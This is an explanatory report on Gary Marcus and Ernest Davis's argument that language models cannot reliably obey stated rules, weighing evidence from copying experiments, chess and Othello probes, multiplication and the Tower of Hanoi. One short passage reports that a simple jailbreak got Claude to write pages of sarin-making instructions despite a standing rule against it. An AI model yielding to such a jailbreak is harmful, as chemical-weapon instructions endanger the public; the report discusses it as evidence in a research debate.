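# Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis on Why Language Models Cannot Reliably Obey Stated Rules

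## What do Marcus and Davis claim, and why would a neural network only approximate a rule?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, are long-standing critics of mainstream artificial intelligence. They have worked together since 2012 and set out their joint case in *Rebooting AI* (2019). Both hold that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, does not by itself produce an understanding of the world. Marcus, mostly writing alone, has drawn a sharper conclusion about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that they can recite a rule and still break it. For example, an LLM can correctly explain that a chess queen cannot jump over a knight and then make that move in a game.

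An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Later rounds of training reward helpful answers, but the model still produces its output one token at a time.

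The training text includes the rules of chess and many games. Nothing in the training procedure requires the network to follow those rules when it continues a game, but it may learn to follow them if that is the best way to predict the moves. The dispute is mainly about whether this happens.

### Defining a rule and fitting one

A programmer who wants y = 3x + 2 writes that rule into the program. The variable x is a placeholder that can take any value, and the program multiplies that value by 3 and adds 2. Given 48,113, it returns 144,341, even if it has never processed that number before. Marcus calls computing by explicit operations over variables symbol manipulation, and algebra, logic and ordinary software all work this way. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) lists its components: variables, the particular values they can take, bindings that tie a value to a variable, and operations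 that work on whatever value is bound.

A network learning the same relation is given example pairs, such as 1 and 5, 2 and 8, and 3 and 11, rather than a formula. Training adjusts its weights until its output for the first number in each pair is close to the second. Infinitely many curves pass through those points, so the network's output for 48,113 depends on which curve its design and training favour.

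Some network designs do favour the right rule. In *Relations between Variables*, the third chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus points out that a network with a single input unit for x and a single output unit for y can learn a straight-line relation and extend it to every value. But such a network can represent almost nothing else. It could never memorise a phone book, for example. The problem arises when a network spreads one variable over many units, as most useful networks do.

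### The copying experiment

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, tested such a network on about the simplest rule possible, which is to return the input unchanged. The network had ten input units, ten output units and ten "hidden" units between them. Each input and output unit stood for one digit of a binary number. When Marcus trained the network on all 1,024 possible inputs, it copied them without difficulty. Then he trained it on even numbers only. An even binary number ends in 0, so the last input unit was never on and the correct answer for the last output unit was always 0. When given ten 1s, this network returned nine 1s followed by a 0. *The Algebraic Mind* has a four-digit version, in which the network copies 1111 as 1110. When Marcus informally gave adults the problem, they answered 1111.

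The cause lies in back-propagation, the usual method for adjusting weights. For a connection into an output unit, the method works out

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activation of the sending unit,

where the error signal is (target − output) × output × (1 − output). Suppose the last output unit starts by giving 0.5. Its target is 0, so the error signal is (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.125, and every active connection into the unit shifts in the direction that lowers its output. Every training example pushes the same way, until the unit gives something close to 0 whatever the input.

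The last input unit is always at 0. Changes to the connections leading out of it are multiplied by that 0, so those connections keep their random starting values. Training the other output units to copy does not train the last one, because the formula for one output unit contains no term for the target of any other. Marcus calls this training independence. The network is in effect solving ten separate problems, and every training example for the tenth fits "always 0".

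Marcus does not call this a malfunction. The probability of a final 1 in the training data is zero, so the network's inference is mathematically defensible, though it differs from the one people make.

By Marcus's reasoning, a network of this sort trained on "an X is an X" with 999 different words would still fail on the thousandth, so more examples of the same kind would not help. In a further run, Marcus first trained the network to copy all the numbers, including odd ones, and then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers. It still failed to reverse the odd ones, although its last unit had by then been trained on many 1s, so the idle unit was not the only problem.

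*The Algebraic Mind* concludes from this that learning a rule means being able to apply it to values one has never seen. Looking up answers in a table, however complete, does not count. Marcus's evidence that people meet this standard includes an experiment he and his colleagues ran with seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then looked longer when a loudspeaker played new syllables in a different pattern ("wo fe fe") than in the old one ("wo fe wo"). The book argues that the right kind of neural network will turn out to implement operations over variables, and most of the chapter compares ways of building one.

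### Networks that pass the test

The obvious reply is to stop training every connection separately. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, ran the copying test on five-digit numbers with two small networks. The first had the usual separate weights, and the second was convolutional, a design common in image recognition that uses the same weights at every position. Both learned the sixteen even numbers perfectly. On the odd numbers, the first network averaged 12% over 100 runs and the convolutional one averaged 100%. A similar arrangement, with weights shared across words, solved the infants' syllable task with unseen syllables, where an ordinary network scored 45%, about the same as guessing. Mitchell and Bowers agree with Marcus that training independence limits standard networks, but they argue that weight sharing removes it and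 that the technique was almost two decades old when Marcus set his challenge.

Critics of Marcus's draft had made a version of this reply before he published. They suggested a network with one input unit and one output unit that slides along the string, copying a digit at a time. Marcus granted that this works, but argued that it works because it carries out a plainly symbolic procedure: for each digit in the string, copy that digit. He made the same kind of point in 2022 in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, where he described convolution as a constraint built into the network before learning starts. On this view, the designers have supplied the operation that the network was supposed to discover.

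This is a fairly strong answer to Mitchell and Bowers. They worked out which symmetry the task had and wired it in, and their first network comes close to the sliding network with all its steps run at once. But they wired in only the equal treatment of every position. The network learned to copy from the examples, and with the same wiring it could have learned to flip every digit instead.

The answer is weaker against transformers, the design behind nearly all LLMs. A transformer also uses the same weights at every position, and its attention mechanism lets each position draw on the content of earlier ones. It can therefore copy a word from earlier text and complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", even though attention was not designed for Marcus's puzzle. An older kind of language network failed on that sentence in Marcus's 1998 tests.

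Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues examined how general this ability is in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023). In one of their tasks, a network sees AA and BB labelled "same" and AB and BA labelled "different", and must then label CC and CD correctly. They proved that ordinary fully connected networks fail at such tasks however much data they get, which supports Marcus's claim. They also proved that a transformer succeeds on any task in a large family of this kind if it gets enough examples with enough variety. The proof covers a very wide, one-layer transformer in which only the final layer learns, so it shows what the design makes possible but doesn't describe any commercial model.

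Producing an unseen symbol proved harder than classifying one. Large transformers failed even to copy such a symbol until Boix-Adserà and colleagues added a single trainable number to each attention head to make copying easy. That comes close to building the operation in, which gives Marcus's answer some support here. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that randomising the numerical codes that stand for tokens also helps. LLMs rarely have to process a truly new token, since they break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces. Marcus conceded in 2020 that any number of solutions "can be hacked together" for the copying task. He offered the task as an example of a wider weakness, poor performance on cases unlike the training data.

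The thesis could become immune to evidence if every network that passes is declared to have been symbolic all along. Marcus saw this danger in 1998 and set a standard by which a network implements a symbolic procedure if it makes the same predictions and its intermediate states correspond to the procedure's own. This is easy to check for a network that slides along a string, but for an LLM it would take a great deal of evidence from inside the model.

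Either way, the copying experiment cannot explain on its own why an LLM breaks rules. If weight sharing and attention let transformers avoid training independence, something else must cause their failures. They may have learned a few operations over variables, such as copying and comparing, but be unable to combine them reliably. Or they may lack something for the rules to apply to.

### Cognitive models and *Rebooting AI*

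To apply the rule that queens cannot jump, a chess player must also know where the pieces stand. Marcus calls this kind of record a world model or cognitive model. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), he defines it as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things, such as the board position inside a chess program. He had already argued in *The Algebraic Mind* that minds need something like a computer's registers, which store the current value of a variable and accept a new one at once. In the book's example, a driver who has always parked in lot L leaves the car in lot E one morning and can still find it that evening, which requires the memory of one event to outweigh years of habit.

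*Rebooting AI* applies the idea to reading. Marcus and Davis take a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy* in which a boy called Almanzo speaks to a Mr. Thompson about a wallet, and Mr. Thompson shouts and slaps his pockets. They argue that a reader gradually builds a mental record of the people, objects and events, and of the relations among them. The reader can then easily see that Mr. Thompson is checking whether his wallet is gone. The record may be as simple as a file on one object and its properties, or as rich as an understanding of a complicated situation.

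The book came out three years before ChatGPT and criticizes deep learning in general. In InfoQ's *Q&A on the Book Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis jointly said that deep learning works well when training data are plentiful and future cases resemble them. Their examples of failure were a self-driving car that does badly in a new city and a program that has learned to read black text on white but has trouble with white text on black. They wanted AI programs to start with some built-in knowledge of time, space and causality, and to reason explicitly about the relations between concepts.

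It was mainly Marcus who applied the argument to language models. In 2020 he reported that when GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, continued a story in which two of six frogs leave a log and three more join, it put the total at seventeen. Current models handle that question easily, but Marcus's diagnosis has not changed. The 2025 post argues that nobody can point to the place in an LLM where it stores its full record of Mr. Thompson, or to a procedure that updates that record. This is a fair description of how LLMs differ from databases, but it does not show that the record is missing, because a network could spread the record over many units, where nobody can readily point to it.

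### Three claims in one

The argument contains three claims that need different evidence. The division and labels are this report's, not Marcus and Davis's.

The behavioural claim is that LLMs break rules they can state, and do so more often on cases unlike their training data. Anyone can test this by giving a model a rule and counting the violations. The mechanism claim is that LLMs break rules because they never form the rule, or never form a world model to apply it to. The remedy claim is that more data and computing power will not fix the problem, and that developers must add symbol manipulation, creating a neurosymbolic hybrid. In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* (2024), Marcus wrote that symbol manipulation "must be part of the mix".

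Breaking a rule doesn't prove that a model only approximates it. People who know how to multiply still slip on long sums, and a model might hold an accurate record of a chessboard but misuse it in a hard position. Correct output doesn't refute the claim either, because a table listing all sixteen four-digit binary numbers will "copy" each one without error, yet it contains no rule. Researchers need to test cases that no plausible training set covers, or look inside the network. In 2025 Marcus knew of only one solid attempt to show a full world model inside a generative system, a 2023 result on the board game Othello.

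Even if today's models fail to form some rule, more varied data might lead them to form it, as happened with the same-or-different task that Boix-Adserà and colleagues studied, or a small change to the architecture might be enough, as it was for copying. A program that checks each move against the rules will cut the number of violations whatever their cause, much as a calculator helps people whether or not they understand multiplication. A hybrid that works is therefore weak evidence about what the LLM inside it had learned.

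## What do the failures at chess, arithmetic and simple constraints show?

Marcus often argues from chess because its rules are exact and appear many times in any large training set. His June 2025 essay on world models describes a game, sent to him by a reader named Jonty Westphal, in which ChatGPT's queen jumped a knight, although ChatGPT answered correctly when Marcus asked it about the rule.

Marcus then asked Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, to look at o3, a newer OpenAI model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Acher got o3 to play an illegal move after four moves in one attempt and six in another. In one position, o3 captured a knight with a pawn that could not legally move because it shielded its own king from the enemy queen. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Acher used a four-move sequence to force an illegal move from that model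 too. He described the result in *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, but cautioned that it was "a very specific example".

Marcus begins with a common opening, in which both sides advance the king's pawn two squares and then bring out a knight. Thousands of web pages list these moves, so a network that has learned what usually comes next can reproduce them without keeping track of the board. White has only twenty first moves, but by the middle of the game there are billions of possible positions, few of which appear in any training text. Whether a bishop can go from c1 to g5 then depends on whether d2, e3 and f4 are empty, which may depend on moves made long before. Marcus concludes that LLMs make illegal moves because "they never induce a proper dynamic world model of the board state".

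### Looking for a board inside the network

Researchers can test this explanation by looking inside a network that has learned a game from records alone. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and every move must trap and flip at least one enemy disc. They trained a small transformer on 20 million randomly generated games, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, they picked one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again, and the error rate was still only 0.02%.

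They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for the same method on an untrained network. Finally, they changed the internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had switched colour. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, so its predictions depended on this internal record of the board.

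This is the Othello result that Marcus mentioned in 2025. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) had reported the same for chess fifteen months earlier, though Marcus knew of no such result for a more complicated game. Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter network to predict the next character in 16 million human games. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a probe read 99.6% of squares correctly, against 74.7% in an untrained network. Karvonen then erased a piece from the network's internal board without changing the written list of moves. The share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92%.

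So training a network to predict the next token can produce a working model of a board. Marcus might object that this isn't a world model in his sense, since the network works out the position from the list of moves instead of keeping a single record and updating it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses a looser definition, a representation or mapping of a world. But his explanation of illegal moves depends only on whether the network has a model in this looser sense, because a network that can work out where the pieces stand has the information he says is missing.

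The same studies give Marcus some support. When Li and colleagues trained their network on roughly 112,000 championship games instead of 20 million random ones, its illegal move rate rose to 5.17%, and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares. The network with the less accurate internal board made more illegal moves, as Marcus would expect. Both studies also used networks trained on a single game, so they don't show that ChatGPT represents a board as accurately.

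Even so, Karvonen's network made two illegal moves per thousand. If these errors are independent, the network would make at least one in its first 40 moves in about 8% of games. An illegal move is therefore poor evidence that a model has no internal representation of the board.

Weak play in strange positions is also ambiguous. The network's score against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when games began with twenty random moves. Karvonen raised it to 43.2% by adding a pattern associated with skilled players to the network's activity. One explanation is that a random start looks like a game between beginners, so the network continues it as beginners would.

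### What the model is shown

Some chess tests give a model only the moves played, so it has to track the board as well as apply the rules. Others show it the current position, and a few also supply the legal moves. People often mix up these conditions when they argue about models and chess.

Early evidence from move lists is mixed, and one game can't settle whether ChatGPT understands the rules. *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* describes a game that ChatGPT invented between two grandmasters. It looked fairly normal until Black gave away a bishop on move 10, and on move 14 Black made an illegal move that exposed its own king. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a game that ChatGPT won on move 19 with a checkmate involving at least six of its pieces, and concludes that ChatGPT "fully understands the rules".

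The format of the prompt also matters. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play much better chess by including three examples and having the model repeat the whole list of moves before choosing the next one. Neither change taught it a new rule, but the repetition may have helped it reconstruct the position.

Showing a model the board removes most of the need for tracking, but not the effect of familiarity. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) points out that public text contains so many openings and annotated games that ordinary chess can't easily separate skill from exposure. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, therefore gave models three sets of 500 positions, each written as a line of code giving the location of every piece. The familiar positions had each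 occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from ten random moves by each side. For the least familiar, the researchers scattered the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board.

Every model's rate of illegal moves rose sharply as the positions became stranger, although the rules never changed. Models using little or no reasoning played the strangest positions no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. This is good evidence for the behavioural claim, and better than any single game, because Pleiss and colleagues deliberately varied how familiar the positions were. But scattered pieces may leave the player to move in check more often, and a player in check has few legal moves, so some of the increase in illegal moves could reflect harder positions rather than unfamiliar ones.

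The best models now rarely make illegal moves in ordinary games. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* records how often each model's first attempt at a move is legal. The site's operators show models the board and the moves so far, allow one retry after an illegal move, and end the game if the retry is illegal too. The last column below is calculated from these rates, assuming that errors are independent.

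| Model | Released | Games | Legal on first attempt | Chance of an illegal attempt in 40 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) | Nov 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | Sept 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high reasoning) | Nov 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | Apr 2026 | 20 | 93.1% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Sept 2023 | 118 | 99.6% | 15% |
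| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nov 2022 | 299 | 47.8% | nearly 100% |
| Program that moves at random | n/a | 2,003 | 100% | 0% |

Many of the samples are small, so the differences among the newest models may not mean much. The last row illustrates what Marcus is asking for. A program that plays terrible chess never makes an illegal move, because its programmer wrote the rules into it. GPT-6 Astra plays far better but still attempts about five illegal moves in a thousand.

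The two GPT-3.5 rows are harder for Marcus to explain. Neither model reasons before answering, yet the Instruct version attempts an illegal move about once in 250 tries and the chat version more than half the time. Dynomight theorizes that the Instruct version does well because it continues a text, while presenting the same task as a chat makes performance worse. Whatever the cause, a language model without reasoning could follow the rules of chess almost all the time in 2023.

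*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports chess tournaments in which models saw the board and the moves but had no tools and no list of legal moves. By Stockfish's evaluation, the models were roughly level early in the game and diverged in the middle. That fits Marcus's point that openings reveal little. But the strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, generally built an advantage after the opening instead of getting lost.

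People make illegal moves too, which is why the rules of the international chess federation include penalties for them. Usually they have overlooked a check or a pin, which is the kind of mistake o3 made with its pawn. Marcus is right that an experienced player would hardly try to jump a queen over a knight. But tournament players have the board in front of them, and few amateurs could finish a game from a written list of moves. A fair comparison would need the error rates of people working under the same conditions as the models, which none of these studies measured.

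### Learning to multiply

Multiplication has no board to track, and its procedure is the same however long the numbers are. Marcus, in *Math is hard*, uses the example 47,323 × 19,223. The school method multiplies the first number by each digit of the second:

- 47,323 × 3 = 141,969
- 47,323 × 20 = 946,460
- 47,323 × 200 = 9,464,600
- 47,323 × 9,000 = 425,907,000
- 47,323 × 10,000 = 473,230,000

The total is 909,690,029. Each line also needs carries. In the first, 7 × 3 is 21, so one writes 1 and carries 2, and 4 × 3 plus the carried 2 makes 14.

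An LLM that gives the answer at once must write it from left to right, so it needs carries from columns it has not yet written. The answer starts with 9, but the two leading digits contribute only 4 × 1 = 4, and the other 5 is carried from columns to the right. The ten-thousands digit depends on five products (3, 18, 6, 14 and 12) and a carry of 6. They add up to 59, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 5.

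The 2023 paper *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* introduced MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records that included step-by-step working. It solved 85.16% of five-digit multiplications, compared with 5.43% for ChatGPT at the time. A version with 500 million parameters solved 83.45%, so making the model four times larger added less than two percentage points. Accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer. In response, Marcus took this to mean that MathGLM generalised by similarity to its training examples and never learned the algorithm, whereas a calculator would score 100% at every length.

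The scores don't fully support that conclusion. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products. A system that followed the correct procedure but got each product right only 99.4% of the time would reach about 85% accuracy. Eight-digit numbers require 64 products, so its accuracy would drop to about 66%. We should therefore expect accuracy to decline steadily with length whether a system makes occasional errors in applying the method or doesn't know the method.

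In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied the networks' internal workings. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, networks of two to twelve layers with standard training all got less than 1% of four-digit multiplications right. A network trained by implicit chain of thought got 100% right. This method starts with training examples that include the intermediate steps, then gradually removes those steps until the network must produce the answer without writing any.

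The researchers could read the running sums from the internal activity of the successful network, but not from that of a standard one. The successful network's early layers multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at particular positions in the text. Later layers retrieved the products needed for each digit of the answer, much as in the columns above. When the researchers added a second training objective, predicting the running sums, to the two-layer design that had failed, its accuracy rose to 99%.

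For the networks with standard training, this supports the mechanism claim better than MathGLM's scores do, because the researchers looked for the intermediate values and did not find them. But it also shows that the failure isn't built into transformers, since a network with no calculator or separate symbolic part learned a procedure that works for four-digit numbers. Marcus's standard for a rule is higher, because someone who understands multiplication can also multiply longer numbers. These accuracies don't show whether the network could.

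The study supports only half of the claim about the remedy. Adding layers did not help, and Bai, Tan and colleagues blame the usual training method, which does not lead a network to connect distant digits in the right way. But a better training signal solved the problem without added symbol manipulation. Marcus could fairly reply that the researchers already knew the algorithm and used it to choose that signal, the running-sum objective. However, a teacher who shows a child the working gives similar help, and the child still learns to multiply.

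*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single line. If a network arranges the products of the digits in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and 321 parameters are enough. MathGLM had about six million times as many. As with the sliding network, the designers built the task's structure into the network, which supports Marcus's view that the right structure can matter far more than size.

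### Rules in a prompt

Marcus's other examples are less controlled. In the June 2025 essay, he describes playing tic-tac-toe against Grok 3 with the letters y and z in place of X and O. He won in four moves, but Grok failed to detect his three in a row and kept playing. He then beat it twice more. Since the letters make no difference to the rules, a program that treated them as variables would play equally well with any pair. But Marcus reports no comparison games with X and O, so Grok may just have been bad at tic-tac-toe. He also acknowledges that other models might do better.

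In another example, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop. Claude announced that it would stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days. Marcus also cites a report by Adam Gleave that a simple jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions) got Claude to write pages of instructions for making sarin, despite a standing instruction not to help with chemical weapons.

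Cases like these prove that a model can break a stated rule, which matters to anyone who plans to rely on it without checks. They don't show how often this happens, because people send Marcus the striking failures and not the thousands of games in which the queen never jumped over a knight.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Chess*, measured obedience to a prompt more systematically. Their prompt allowed a model only to request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. A model lost if it failed three times in a row to choose a valid action, or if it took ten conversation turns without moving. The opponent played at random. Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games through such errors, and reasoning models lost 24.4%. Some models differed greatly from these averages. GPT-4o made no game-ending errors of this kind in 30 games, while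 the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lost 60% of its games to them.

These models are now old. On chessbenchllm, whose prompt requires a single move in a fixed notation, the three late-2026 models in the table gave a legal move on the first attempt 98.2% to 99.8% of the time. That test is narrower, with one kind of answer and no choice of actions, so the two sets of figures don't measure progress on the same task.

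The models in *LLM Chess* could ask for the board and the legal moves whenever they needed them, so a missing chessboard does not easily explain their failures. Small changes to the setup also had large effects. When Kolasani and colleagues put the same information directly into the prompt and made moving the only available action, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Removing the list of legal moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 61.7% to 36.7% but raised o4-mini's to 86.7%.

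Marcus wrote of the sarin case that Claude also lacks a world model of its own conversation, and he could answer that a model that loses track of which actions it may take might have the same problem. But if every broken rule counts as evidence of a missing model of something, no behavioural test can refute the claim about mechanism. To support that claim, someone would have to say in advance what record a model needs to follow a rule, and then look for that record, as Li, Karvonen and the Chicago researchers did.

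## Have reasoning models refuted the claim, and how did Marcus and Davis answer?

Many of the failures that Marcus and Davis publish disappear within a year or two. The blogger Scott Alexander made this a general objection in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022). He took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in Marcus's tests and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. In one prompt, two trophies are on a table and another is added; GPT-2 gave the total as five, while the newer model correctly gave three. Alexander described a cycle in which Marcus names a task that supposedly requires real understanding, a bigger model does it, and Marcus finds a slightly harder one. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* later reported that GPT-4 succeeded at 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed.

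In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the answers had improved but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, a lack of cognitive models of the world, had gone away. Davis had noticed that Alexander retested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so the retest could not reveal prompts that only the new model got wrong. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access.

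Alexander refused the bet because he expected Marcus and Davis to succeed. Marcus could win against almost any system that makes occasional mistakes, so a win would be little evidence about world models. In a second post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that language models would never solve. He had also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and Alexander asked whether the child had a world model.

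In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just like GPT-3, only bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Developers have since done more than make models bigger, including adding new kinds of training and access to tools, so today's models could pass the test without obliging him to make the video.

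A better test would measure how often models break a rule on familiar and unfamiliar cases, as Pleiss and colleagues did with chess positions, and repeat this with each new generation of models. If the gap between the two error rates closed in models without any added symbolic parts, Marcus's reply would fail. If the gap persisted while the total number of errors fell, Alexander's cycle would be real but Marcus would still be partly right.

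### The Tower of Hanoi

Both sides could now test the claim on reasoning models such as o3. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third. The player may move only one disk at a time, may take only the top disk from a peg, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

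To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the other n − 1 disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The minimum is 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each size and counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the disks ended up in the right place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and was close to zero for larger towers. In the eight-disk failures, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although they were still well under their output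 limits.

The researchers then put the solution into the prompt, as a short program in plain language that the model only had to carry out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found the same with a puzzle about swapping checkers. That result is weaker evidence because the procedure they supplied was a trial-and-error search, so the model still had to find the solution itself.

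The Hanoi result is a nearly ideal example of the behavioural claim, because the procedure was in the prompt and the models still failed to follow it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus connected the result to his 1998 argument that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data. He added that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957.

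### Slips or a missing rule?

If a model has learned the rule but makes random errors on 0.1% of its moves, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the power of the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move | Perfect solutions at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |

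As with long multiplication, the success rate can therefore collapse without any change in how well the model knows the rule.

However, random slips at a steady rate do not fit Apple's results. Solving an eight-disk tower means solving a seven-disk tower twice, plus one extra move, so the success rate for eight should be roughly the square of the rate for seven. Marcus read Claude's accuracy at seven disks as a little under 80%. Even 80% would predict about 64% at eight, but Claude solved almost none, so its moves must have become less accurate as the puzzle grew.

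Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance by running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens. It failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with the usual randomness. This shows that random sampling did not cause the collapse, but it doesn't rule out slips, because the model's most probable token can still be wrong.

### The objections to Apple's study

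The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen argued that the models ran out of room for their answers. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows a complete answer for 12 disks but not for 13. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the sizes above 12 in a revised version of their paper. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Marcus answered in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that the objection therefore doesn't explain the main result. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that models cut their answers short, quoting one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it contains an illegal move near the start.

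Lawsen's second objection was correct. In Apple's river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, no solution exists, so Apple had marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases. But the models had mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and some went wrong as early as the fourth crossing. Marcus dismissed Lawsen's paper as an error-ridden joke in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, which was unfair to Lawsen on this point.

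Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and in a small number of trials they nearly always wrote a correct one. Shojaee and colleagues had ruled out code because they wanted to test whether models could follow the steps themselves. Marcus compared this restriction to a mathematics exam that bans software, and he counted the success with code as a win for neurosymbolic AI. Lawsen's result does not refute the behavioural claim, because Marcus says LLMs can write out the right procedure without being able to follow it.

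Marcus himself raised a different weakness, that many people also fail at eight disks. He answered that people invented computers to do such work without mistakes, and that artificial general intelligence should be at least as reliable. That is reasonable to want from a product, but it doesn't address whether a model understands the puzzle. If people who understand the puzzle fail at eight disks, then failing at eight disks is poor evidence that a model doesn't understand it.

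His argument about larger models was stronger. He accepted that they might do better, but argued that nobody can tell in advance which model is big enough for which problem. For example, someone who tested a model on six disks would have had no warning that it would fail on eight.

### A million moves without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that an LLM-based system had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without special training in reasoning, and gave it no tools.

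They asked for one move at a time. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt. The harness, the ordinary software that runs a model and handles its output, discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong. It kept prompting the model until one answer led every other by three votes.

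Voting makes a large difference. If the model is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to one rival, the chance that the wrong answer gets k votes ahead first is

(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, this is about one in a billion, so the chance of any mistake in a million moves is about 0.1%. Without voting, a perfect run would be practically impossible. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was only roughly true, and one position took 18 rounds to settle.

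The accuracy of single moves matters more to the dispute with Marcus than the final score does. That accuracy did not fall noticeably as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. The most accurate of the commercial models they compared was o3-mini, which also collapsed in Apple's study. So o3-mini could apply the rules to a large tower when given the current position, but it ran into trouble when it had to produce a long series of moves in one go.

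This is evidence against the part of the mechanism claim that says LLMs never form the rule. It is easier to reconcile with the other part, that they lack a lasting record of the situation to apply the rule to, because here the harness supplied that record by giving the model a fresh written copy of the position each time. The model still worked out every update to the record itself, with voting to catch its errors.

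The comparison with Apple's study is inexact because Apple's procedure requires a model to remember which of many nested subtasks it is in, whereas each step in Meyerson and colleagues' test depended only on the position and the last move. Meyerson and colleagues also stress that they tested execution, not insight, since they supplied both the strategy and the division into steps.

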